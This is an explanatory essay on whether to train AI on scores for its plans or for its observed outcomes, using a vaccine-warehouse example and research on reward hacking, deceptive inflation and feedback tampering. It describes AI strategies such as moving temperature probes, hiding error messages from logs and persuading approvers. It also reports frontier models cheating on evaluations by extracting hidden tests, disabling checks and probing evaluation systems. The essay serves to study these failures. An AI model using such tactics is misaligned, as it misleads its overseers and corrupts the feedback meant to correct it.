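# Judging an AI's plans or its outcomes: manipulable evidence against limited foresight

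## What it takes to judge a plan and to judge an outcome

Developers train many AI systems by having an evaluator score what the system does, then making high-scoring behaviour more common. The evaluator may be a person, another AI model, or a person working with one. Plan-level feedback is a score for a proposed action or plan, given before anyone has seen its consequences. Outcome-level feedback is a score given afterwards, based on what appears to have happened. AI safety researchers disagree about which is better to train on. A capable system may learn to corrupt the observations that outcome-level feedback depends on. Plan-level feedback requires an evaluator who can foresee consequences and who won't approve a bad plan because the AI described it well.

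### A vaccine warehouse

Suppose an AI runs the refrigeration of a vaccine warehouse, and the owner wants a lower electricity bill. The AI can change the compressor schedule, the defrost cycle, the target temperatures and the position of the temperature probes. The evaluator can read each proposed change and the AI's explanation, then score the change before the AI makes it. Or she can let the AI make the changes and score the temperature logs and the bill a month later.

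The owner wants cheap refrigeration and vaccines that still work, but it is hard to see whether a vaccine still works. A single exposure to freezing temperatures destroys some liquid vaccines that contain an aluminium adjuvant, and patients who receive those doses don't know they are unprotected. The temperature log is therefore used as a proxy for potency. In *Vaccine Storage and Handling* (2026), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tells providers not to use vaccines stored outside the recommended temperatures unless someone has confirmed that they remain safe and effective.

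Vaccine storage often goes wrong with no AI involved. For *Vaccines for Children Program Vulnerabilities in Vaccine Management*, US health department inspectors visited 45 medical practices in a federal vaccination programme and took their own temperature readings for two weeks. *Inspectors flag gaps in Vaccines for Children program*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, reports that at 76% of the practices, vaccine spent a total of at least five hours at the wrong temperature.

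### Two estimates of the same quantity

Call the true value of a result V: how good it is by the standard the evaluator would apply if she were fully informed. She never observes V. She estimates it, from different information in the two cases:

$$\hat V_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}_H[V \mid p, e] \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{outcome}} = \mathbb{E}_H[V \mid o]$$

Here p is the plan, e is the AI's explanation of it, o is the observations, and the subscript H marks an average over the evaluator's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

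The first estimate takes foresight, because she has to predict how the plan would work through an August heatwave and with a loading door that opens at five in the morning. For the second, she uses hindsight to reason backward from the log and the bill to the states of the warehouse that could have produced them. Hindsight is usually easier because the consequences have already happened, so she doesn't have to predict them. This is the main attraction of outcome-level feedback, but it holds only as long as the observations came about in the way she supposes.

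Researchers can keep the two kinds of information apart. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), a language model grades an agent's written plan using only the goal, the available tools and the plan itself. The researchers instruct it not to refer to what the agent did next or whether it succeeded. They score adherence to the plan separately, which is sensible because a good score for a plan is worth little if the AI then does something else.

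Even an honest evaluator makes mistakes with either estimate. Her mistake when nobody has shaped the evidence or the plan to mislead her is competence error. On the plan side she may simply forget the loading door. On the outcome side the trouble is often that different events leave the same trace. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evaluators as compressing many features of behaviour into one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same mark. A log of hourly averages compresses in this way too: an hour with a twenty-minute freeze in it can look like an ordinary hour. (The technical name for the evaluator's position is partial observation.)

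### How training finds the evaluator's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually favours behaviour that earned high rewards. Nobody specifies how it should earn them. If some behaviour raises the reward without raising true value, training reinforces it just as it would a real improvement.

The result is reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as achieving high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells an early example from 2016, in which a cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any mess and so closes its cameras.

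Manipulation error is the additional mistake an evaluator makes when training has selected, or the AI has altered, what she sees in a way that raises the score. It doesn't require deceptive intent. Suppose a hundred proposals have equal true value, and the evaluator's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. If she scores a proposal picked at random, she is right on average. If the AI submits only the proposal that will score highest, she overestimates it by about 2.5σ on average. She judges each proposal as accurately as before, but the one with the highest score is the one she overestimates most.

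An experimenter who knows the true value can measure something close to this division. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines a signed gap for a system π,

$$g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi),$$

where Ĵ is its performance as scored and J its true performance, both on a common scale. For the system before optimisation, π₀, the gap g(π₀) reflects ordinary miscalibration, and the difference g(π) − g(π₀) is what optimisation added. The first is roughly competence error and the second roughly manipulation error. Only roughly, because optimisation may also carry the system into unfamiliar territory, where an honest evaluator would have judged badly anyway.

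Interference with the feedback itself can be tested more directly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) compares the feedback that the evaluation function produced with the feedback that reached the agent, and counts an episode as tampering if the two ever differ by more than a fixed threshold. The test requires a clean copy of the feedback. A warehouse owner could get something like one by bringing her own thermometer, as the vaccine inspectors did.

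Some hacks fit within one scored action, which Farquhar and colleagues call single-step reward hacking. The AI might submit a bad compressor schedule with a misleading explanation and get a high score for it. Multi-step reward hacking works only if the AI takes at least two steps. For example, the AI might move the probes closer to the cooling coils in March, which saves nothing by itself, and then let the far aisles warm up in April. The bill falls, and the log doesn't show the warming because the AI moved the probes.

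Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach this trick because it credits an action with the rewards that follow it. At step i it seeks to maximise the expected value of

$$r_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j ,$$

where r is the reward at each step, T the last step and γ a discount between 0 and 1. April's high reward thus reinforces what the AI did in March. Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term, which amounts to setting γ to zero. The probe move then earns whatever score the evaluator gave the probe move, and nothing from April.

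People often conflate myopic optimisation with plan-level feedback, but a developer can use either without the other. Myopia limits which rewards reinforce an action, while plan-level feedback limits what the evaluator knows when she sets a reward. A developer could add up plan scores over many months with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the AI might then learn to make early proposals that leave the evaluator more inclined to approve later ones. Or the developer could train myopically and still wait for the logs before scoring each change. MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' method, combines myopic optimisation with approval given in advance, and an older proposal for "approval-directed agents" had a similar aim.

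### Four ways to be wrong

Either kind of feedback can suffer from either kind of error, which makes four cases.

| | Competence error: nobody has shaped what the evaluator sees | Manipulation error: training or the AI has shaped what she sees |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-level feedback | Poor foresight. She approves a night-time shutdown and forgets the loading door. | Persuasion. The AI's explanation omits the door, or argues convincingly that it does not matter. |
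| Outcome-level feedback | Misread evidence. Hourly averages hide a short freeze, and she gives the month full marks. | Tampering. The AI moves a probe to a colder spot, or writes a false log. |

The last cell covers both sensor tampering and fabricated evidence. Sensor tampering is interference with the instruments, logs or tests through which the evaluator observes the outcome. Fabricated evidence is a false report, dataset or document about the outcome, which the AI can produce without touching a sensor. Tampering can be drastic or subtle. *REALab* (2020) contrasts permanently replacing a system for collecting user ratings, so that it always returns the maximum, with steering a user's attention so that the average rating drifts upward. Designers can more easily rule out the drastic version in advance, but it also offers a larger gain to any search that optimises the observed rating.

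Most statements of the dispute use only two of the four cells: outcomes can be manipulated, and people may lack the competence to judge plans. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), the post that popularised the contrast, leans this way. It was written for Ought, which was then building the research assistant Elicit. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that a sufficiently capable system trained on outcomes will eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easier way to a high evaluation. They also made the practical argument that there are hardly any outcomes to train on for long-range forecasting or policy. They claimed almost no new ideas and gave most of the credit to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, but overviews of alignment research from 2022, 2023 and 2024 all link to the post.

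The standard worry about judging plans is that good ones may look bad. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players at first thought was a blunder. An evaluator scoring moves in advance would probably have rated it poorly.

Both worries are sound, but the two neglected cells also contain plenty of problems. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), Steven Byrnes expects an AI whose plans are audited to write increasingly elaborate explanations, which will gradually turn into manipulation and then into disinformation wherever the auditors cannot check. Farquhar and colleagues also conclude from their incentive analysis that their own method still gives the AI a reason to influence whoever approves its actions.

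Evidence can be misread even when nobody has tampered with it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution to a problem about face masks. The solution reaches the correct answer, 12, but relies on the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". Anyone who marks only the answer gives it full credit.

One decent argument supports the lopsided framing. Byrnes accepts a point he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that a habit of making proposals look better than they are is not the sort that leads an AI out of human control, whereas seizing the sensors might be. But this argument is about how bad each failure could get, not how often each happens. If an AI hides the fact that a vaccine is spoiled, the vaccine is equally spoiled whether the AI used a false log or a persuasive proposal.

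### The other "process supervision"

"Process supervision" often means judging actions in advance, but the term is also used for marking mathematical reasoning step by step, which is rather different. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label individual steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. They used the labels to train a reward model, a model that predicts the evaluator's score, and had it pick the best of many candidate solutions. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems in a competition-style set. Reward models trained on final answers alone did worse.

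This is good evidence about marking mathematics, but much weaker evidence about judging plans for a warehouse. A person checking a line of algebra can mostly tell from the page whether it is right, while whether a defrost schedule is good depends on what will happen to the vaccine.

Many step labels also come from outcomes. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of methods that derive step scores from final results without human marking. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a strong step-checker trained on 3,200 solutions labeled only as right or wrong. In mathematics, where the model can't alter the answer key, this saves a lot of labeling work. In the warehouse, the same method would score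 each proposal by the logs it led to, so the tampering problem would return.

Research on mathematics also addresses a different question, mostly whether models learn faster from feedback on steps or on outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the training data cover the possibilities, learning from outcomes takes no more data than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the length of the task. The theorem does not address whether the learner can fake its outcomes.

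Safety writers also use the phrase to mean different things. Stuhlmüller and Byun want systems built from small parts that people understand. In Karnofsky's version, as Byrnes reconstructs it, an AI may think unobserved for five hours and then propose an email, as long as it has no contact with the outside world during that time and is never trained on the email's real consequences. Plan-level feedback requires someone to decide the score before the consequences arrive, but it doesn't require the AI's private reasoning to be visible.

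### A rule of thumb

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using grade-school word problems. A model that learned only from final answers got the answer wrong about as often as one that learned to imitate human-written solutions, 23.5% against 22.3%. But among its correct answers, 19.8% contained a faulty step, against 11.4% for the imitator. (The human raters often disagreed about what counted as faulty, so the second pair of figures is noisy.)

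They concluded from this and from more general considerations that outcome-based feedback suits cases with a reliable and complete metric, and process-based feedback suits the rest. Process-based feedback here means feedback on each action individually, and they extend the contrast in a footnote from reasoning steps to actions of any kind.

One consideration behind the rule is that process feedback demands more human understanding. A developer can optimise the layout of a computer chip against measured power consumption and area, but judging the design choices one by one takes an expert in chip layout. The other consideration is tampering. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction may nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead score each action as it comes, the assistant might still shift their preferences, but their later satisfaction adds nothing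 to the reward for the earlier action, so training does not favour the nudge. The alternative is to keep penalising tampering, which works only when someone can detect it.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the tampering argument and that mathematics was a poor place to test it, because wrong steps usually spoil the answer, whereas in other settings bad behaviour can raise the score. Their outcome-trained reward model even matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the outcome labels it was trained on (77%).

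The rule seems to favour judging plans in the warehouse case. The electricity bill is reliable but covers only cost. The temperature log covers more of what matters, but the AI controls where the probes sit, and no log measures potency. However, the rule depends only on the metric, so it favours plan-level feedback even if the owner cannot tell a good defrost schedule from a ruinous one. A metric's reliability can also change. The same log may be trustworthy while an engineer runs the compressors, but not once the engineer is replaced by an AI that can work out what moving a probe would do.

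## Why feedback on observed outcomes rewards looking good

In the vaccine warehouse, the AI changes a setting, and the change affects the temperature of the vaccine. Probes turn the temperature into a log. The owner reads the log, forms a belief about the vaccine, and gives a score that reflects her belief:

$$\text{action} \to \text{state of the world} \to \text{observation} \to \text{belief} \to \text{score}$$

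Each of these links can break by accident. A sensible change may coincide with a power cut. A probe may happen to sit in the coldest corner. The owner may misread the log or give a good decision a low score because it ended badly. Training responds only to the score, so it reinforces any break that raises the score.

In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, an AI had to make a simulated robot hand grasp a ball while evaluators watched on video. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the hand was sometimes only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it was grasping the ball and gave positive feedback. To get this feedback, the AI only had to place the hand where it looked right from the camera's angle, without tampering with the camera.

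### The return as it looks to the evaluator

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of attempts by the AI, a program infers from the comparisons how much they value each attempt, and developers train the AI to produce attempts with high inferred value.

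An attempt is a sequence of states $\vec s$. Its return $G(\vec s)$ is the total reward it deserves, given everything that happened. The evaluator sees only the observations $\vec O(\vec s)$, and from them she forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each sequence of states that might lie behind what she saw. The return as it looks to her is the average over that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B\big(\vec s\,' \mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s\,').$$

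A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions. Averaging G over the sequences that π produces gives its true performance J(π), and averaging G_obs gives its apparent performance J_obs(π). Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that it therefore favours the policy with the highest J_obs, given unlimited comparisons and provided each state always produces the same observation. They assume an evaluator who makes random errors but tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected return, and they admit that this assumes people judge better than the evidence suggests.

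She can be wrong about an attempt in two directions, so they define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)\big), \qquad E^-(\vec s) = \max\big(0,\; G(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)\big).$$

They then define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a reference policy, using a bar for the average under a policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if the evaluator overrates it more than the reference (higher $\bar E^+$) and it looks better (higher J_obs). It shows overjustification if the evaluator underrates it less than the reference (lower $\bar E^-$) but it does worse (lower J).

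Informing people is usually good, but an AI that overjustifies does too much of it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have been enough, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, a refrigeration AI might open the doors every hour to photograph the vials. Neither definition depends on what the AI intends.

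### What the theorem proves

Their main result on these failures, Theorem 4.5, again requires that each state always produces the same observation. If a truly optimal policy π* does not maximize J_obs, and a policy π_obs maximizes J_obs but is not truly optimal, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both relative to π*.

The proof rests on one identity. For any policy, overestimation minus underestimation equals the difference between apparent and true performance:

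$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

The right-hand side is the signed gap g(π) from the previous section. The policy that RLHF favours looks better than π* but performs worse, so its gap is larger. The gap can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. If overestimation rises, the policy is deceptively inflating its performance, because it also looks better. If underestimation falls, the policy is overjustifying, because it also performs worse.

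This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't establish how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or by how much. Overestimation by itself also isn't a sign that training went wrong. In some of Lang and colleagues' small examples, RLHF picks the best action even though the evaluator overrates it. In another, it picks a second-rate action that is better than it looks, because the best action leaves the same evidence as a terrible one.

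### A hidden error message

In their most frequent example, an AI installs software on someone's computer. The evaluator reads a log of the results, and the AI can keep error messages out of that log by adding a few characters to its command.

A simplified version shows the arithmetic. Let a successful installation be worth 1 and a failed one −1, and suppose that a log without errors makes the evaluator 80% sure of success. If the AI fails and leaves the error message in, she gives it −1, which is correct. If it fails and hides the message, she gives it

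$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6,$$

an overestimate of 1.6. Hiding the message did nothing for the installation.

She also gives 0.6 to a real success, since the log looks the same, which underrates it by 0.4. Once the AI hides its errors, every installation scores 0.6 whether it worked or not, so the AI gains nothing by working carefully. Suppose its only options are to install carefully, succeed 90% of the time and leave any errors visible, or to install carelessly, succeed half the time and hide any errors.

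| | True value | Score | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, errors visible | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Careless, errors hidden | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The careless method wins in the table. Lang and colleagues' result, as restated in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is that a worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error shifts in its favour by at least as much as the true value it gives up. Here the error shifts by 0.96, from −0.36 to +0.60, which is more than the 0.80 of true value lost.

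The careless method is a clear case of deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the average underestimate falls from 0.36 to 0.20. But the underestimate falls only because the careless AI has fewer successes for the evaluator to underrate, not because the AI explains itself too much. The definitions are useful for the proof, but they don't always describe behaviour well.

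Lang and colleagues' own version differs only in that a success always leaves a confirmation. A log with neither a confirmation nor an error therefore means that the AI either skipped the installation or hid a failure. A failure loses 5 points, and hiding it loses a further r. As long as the installation is worth attempting, hiding errors gets the higher score whenever the evaluator, seeing such a log, puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, training favours hiding errors unless she is more than 83% sure that the log conceals a failure. In their simulations, the learned policy switched at exactly the predicted threshold.

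Making the evaluator more suspicious isn't enough, as the paper's second example shows. The AI has installed one package and may install another. This time a successful installation leaves no message, and neither does skipping it, but a failed installation leaves an error. The AI can also turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces pages of output that the user doesn't want.

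Suppose the second package is worth 5 points, a failed attempt loses 1, the long log loses 1, and installation works 90% of the time. The best plan is to install quietly. But if the evaluator believes with probability q that a silent log means success, skipping the job scores 5q, while installing quietly scores only 4.5q − 0.1, because the AI occasionally fails where she can see it. Installing with a detailed log scores 3.5. Installing quietly therefore never gets the best score, whatever the value of q. The AI learns to skip the job and take the credit if q is above 0.7, and to produce the long log if q is lower.

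A still simpler example in their appendix doesn't assume that the evaluator weighs probabilities. An honest attempt at the task sometimes produces a visible error, while skipping the task never does. If she prefers clean logs, she will rate skipping highest, and if she prefers logs with errors, she will rate deliberately causing errors highest. Either way, RLHF based on her feedback never favors the honest attempt over both alternatives. To change that, she needs to see more or know more about how the AI works.

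### Knowing how the AI works

Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for every policy if the evaluator knows the AI's policy exactly, knows how the environment behaves and updates her beliefs perfectly. Suppose she knows that the careless installer hides every error and succeeds half the time. A clean log then leaves her 50% confident that the installation succeeded, so she scores it 0, the policy's true value. She still overrates each failure by 1 and underrates each success by 1, but these cancel out on average, and the careful installer now scores 0.8 to the careless installer's 0. The AI can still hide its errors, but it gains nothing by doing so.

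They call these assumptions unrealistic and point out that such an evaluator could score the AI correctly without looking at any logs, because she could calculate how well its policy would do. She would be a perfect judge of plans. That makes the result less reassuring for outcome-level feedback, because avoiding the problem requires the same foresight that looking at outcomes was supposed to make unnecessary. Training also keeps changing the policy, so if 80% was the right level of trust in January, it may be far too high by June.

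*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed the preferences they gave, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In simulated experiments, it was often a mistake for evaluators to assume that the agent would act optimally. Developers could therefore improve feedback by telling evaluators what the AI can and can't do, though developers would have to know this themselves.

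Another option is to correct for the evaluator's beliefs in the learning algorithm. If the developer knows that an evaluator believed the robot hand had grasped the ball, he can treat her approval as approval of grasping and stop rewarding the AI for hovering in front of the ball. Lang and colleagues tried this in four variants of their software examples, giving the algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs. The corrected algorithm found the truly optimal policy in three variants, while ordinary RLHF found it in none.

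Her feedback may not determine her values, even when her beliefs are known exactly. In the first software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI had switched off error messages, so we cannot tell from her comparisons of logs whether she values those two successes differently. An algorithm could infer that she loves successes with error messages switched off, and nothing in her feedback would contradict it.

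Lang and Forré make the approach somewhat more realistic. People don't hold probabilities over every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré model the evaluator as judging a set of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", based on her beliefs about how far each is present. They also separate two problems that the earlier model combined: the evaluator may not see everything the AI did, or she may see it all but be unable to judge it, as with a long mathematical proof. Even a complete recording would solve only the first problem. They give conditions under which the developer can fully recover the evaluator's values, and suggest using large AI models to estimate her beliefs. The work is theoretical and still requires a good enough model of those beliefs.

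Li and colleagues train a second model, a monitor, to read the AI's full record of actions and point out deception. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claims and turns the valid ones into penalties. The method's guarantee holds only if the expected penalty exceeds whatever the AI gains from the evaluator's mistakes. In experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception more than the strongest alternatives did. It only helps where a full and truthful record exists, such as a log that includes the command that suppressed an error message. If no probe measured a temperature, the monitor has no reading to check.

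### False reports and insecure feedback

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world. Their model includes an AI that moves a temperature probe, because the probe's position is part of that state. But it leaves out an AI that tells the evaluator what happened. They give the example of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing.

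The identity behind the theorem would still hold if reports were added, because it compares only the score with the true value. However, the theoretical model doesn't specify how much an evaluator should believe a report when training rewards its author for a high score. Some evidence suggests that such training affects honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of a model different beliefs about whether its grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. Those beliefs affected how often the model fabricated reports much more late in reinforcement learning than early on. The next section covers recorded cases of false reports and tampering, and how often people catch them.

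After the evaluator decides on a score, it still has to reach the learning algorithm. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the score arrives intact. *REALab* calls this the secure feedback assumption, which means that the reward the agent receives always matches the true reward, whatever the agent does. This is reasonable for a simulated game, where the reward comes from outside the simulation and no move can alter it, but less reasonable in a warehouse where the owner types her scores into a computer on a network that the AI manages.

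The alternative model in *REALab* adds a corruption function c between the feedback that the evaluator gives, D, and the feedback that the agent receives, D̃. Leaving out the queries that the agent can also send, this is

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, D_{t+1}),$$

where S is the state of the world. The agent's actions change S, so they can change what it receives even when D itself is correct. The evaluator's mind is part of the world too, so the same function can represent an AI that manipulates her preferences.

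The researchers, all at DeepMind, built a simulated 3D world in which agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks in the same room represents the reward, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes its own reward. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on the value of each action and maximised that value one step at a time. It collected apples as intended until an apple happened to bring it next to a block, and then it picked the block up.

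These are simple agents in a world designed to make tampering possible, so we can't infer from the experiment how often tampering would happen elsewhere. It does show that the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning can't describe the problem, because it includes only one reward and so can't distinguish the reward the agent received from the one it should have received.

Collecting all the data before training can prevent the agent from tampering with the feedback, because it never acts while it learns. But *REALab* expects most real systems to alternate between learning and acting, which would let the agent tamper again. Checking the feedback can also be expensive. For example, an AI that runs a trading firm might alter the calculation of net profit. The owners could test the figure by regularly selling everything for cash, but that would cost so much that they might go a long time without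 finding out that assets reported as worth a million dollars would sell for ten dollars.

### Delay, unseen costs and luck

Outcomes can mislead even when the log is accurate and the AI has done nothing to shape it, because some consequences arrive after the score. If the AI saves electricity by switching the compressors on and off in short bursts, the bill falls this month, but the compressors may wear out three years later. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training AI with simulated hindsight, criticises Lang and colleagues' model for counting only the value realised during the interaction and leaving out how the user fares afterwards. Waiting longer before scoring would help, but the developer would get fewer scores to train on. *REALab* expects AI assistants to steer users towards short-term satisfaction, partly because short-term results are plentiful.

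Other downsides never appear in the observations. The electricity bill doesn't include the staff's time, and neither the bill nor the log would show that the AI had made the loading bay unpleasant to work in. Adding measurements captures more of what matters, but usually not all of it, and training will favour sacrificing what is left out if doing so raises the score.

Luck is the most familiar problem. In the first experiment in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and should add five years to the patient's life, but kills 8% of those who have it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, although they had the same information about the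 risks each time. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that outcomes should not affect the rating showed an effect of 0.64 standard deviations, though this estimate is imprecise. Telling evaluators to ignore luck is therefore unlikely to remove the effect.

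Outcome bias is less harmful in training an AI, however, than in a malpractice trial, because reinforcement learning averages over many decisions instead of judging one. If the owner scores each month by how the vaccine fared, good and bad luck should roughly cancel. Rare disasters are the serious problem. Suppose the AI saves money by switching off the backup cooling, and this has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of destroying the entire stock. There is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong over 100 months of training, in which case the AI gets a better score every month for taking a terrible risk. An evaluator who read the proposal and knew the odds could reject it on the first day.

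An AI can also learn to hide bad luck. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the AI sometimes starts in a bad position by chance. Training can then favour a route that earns less reward but makes the bad start indistinguishable from a better one. With other rewards, the AI gives up some reward to reveal that it started well.

Baron and Hershey called their students' use of outcomes a bias because the students already knew everything relevant that the doctor knew. When an evaluator knows less than the decision-maker, a bad outcome may be evidence that the decision-maker ignored a danger he never mentioned. Baron and Hershey thought outcomes were especially appropriate to use when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. An AI trained to get its plans approved may well have that motive. If it left the loading door out of its proposal, a month of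 temperature readings could expose the omission, provided that the AI doesn't also control the probes.

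## How AI systems corrupt measurements and how well this is caught

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, got three very different estimates of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model had cheated. METR usually measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model succeeds half the time.

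| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR counts a run as cheating if the model did better by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallowed. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered information about hidden tests or extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software.

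The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. To judge what the model could do, it relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. (OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

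Someone who saw only the scores would have credited the model with more than 270 hours, over 20 times METR's standard estimate. But the standard estimate may also be wrong, because a model that cheats on a task could sometimes have solved it honestly. Once a model cheats often enough, an evaluator can learn little from its score about how capable it is.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

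### How often models cheat in tests

Hamin and Edelman, writing in November 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. They divide it into solution contamination, where the model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

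CAISI searched its old test records for cases where models had looked up answers or gamed the grader. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models succeeded by looking up answers online in at least 0.3% of the records. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, they succeeded by finding later versions of the code in 0.1% and by gaming the grader in 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench. That test asks a model to show that it can exploit a known security flaw, for instance by making a server unresponsive, and some models overwhelmed the server without using the flaw.

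Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried at least once to guess the secret string that a Cybench challenge asks for, and none guessed right. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which is sensor tampering in the strict sense. This always failed because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

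The grader gaming that succeeded on SWE-bench Verified did not change the tests. When the model o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check inside the program fail, it disabled the check. Protecting the measuring instrument is therefore worthwhile but not enough. Even if the warehouse owner bolted down her temperature probes, the AI could still direct cold air at them.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers newer models in cybersecurity tests. Every model tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

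These figures and CAISI's don't show that cheating has risen sharply, because AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes, on different tasks. AISI also found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. It suspects that the details of training matter more, but five models from two developers are too few to settle that.

Test conditions can greatly change the rate of reward hacking. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 eventually hacked every run of one research-engineering task. Reward hacking was over 43 times more common in the set of tasks that included this one than in another set. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the whole scoring function, but the agent software was also different and the tasks were perhaps harder.

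A one-week project, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found that o3 reward hacked in 10 out of 10 runs. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but adding a more situational instruction reduced the count to 3 out of 10. The samples are tiny, but a fall from 10 to 3 is unlikely to be luck. Reports of a model's cheating rate should therefore include the instructions it was given.

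Impossible tasks seem especially likely to lead to cheating. AISI accidentally gave one model a challenge that had no solution. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt caused no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

### Did training teach them to cheat?

METR, CAISI and AISI were testing models, not training them, so the cheating they recorded earned the models no reward. Their results show that the models sometimes cheat, but not that they learned to from outcome-level feedback. A model might also cheat because the instructions were ambiguous, the task was broken, or its training data described people doing something similar.

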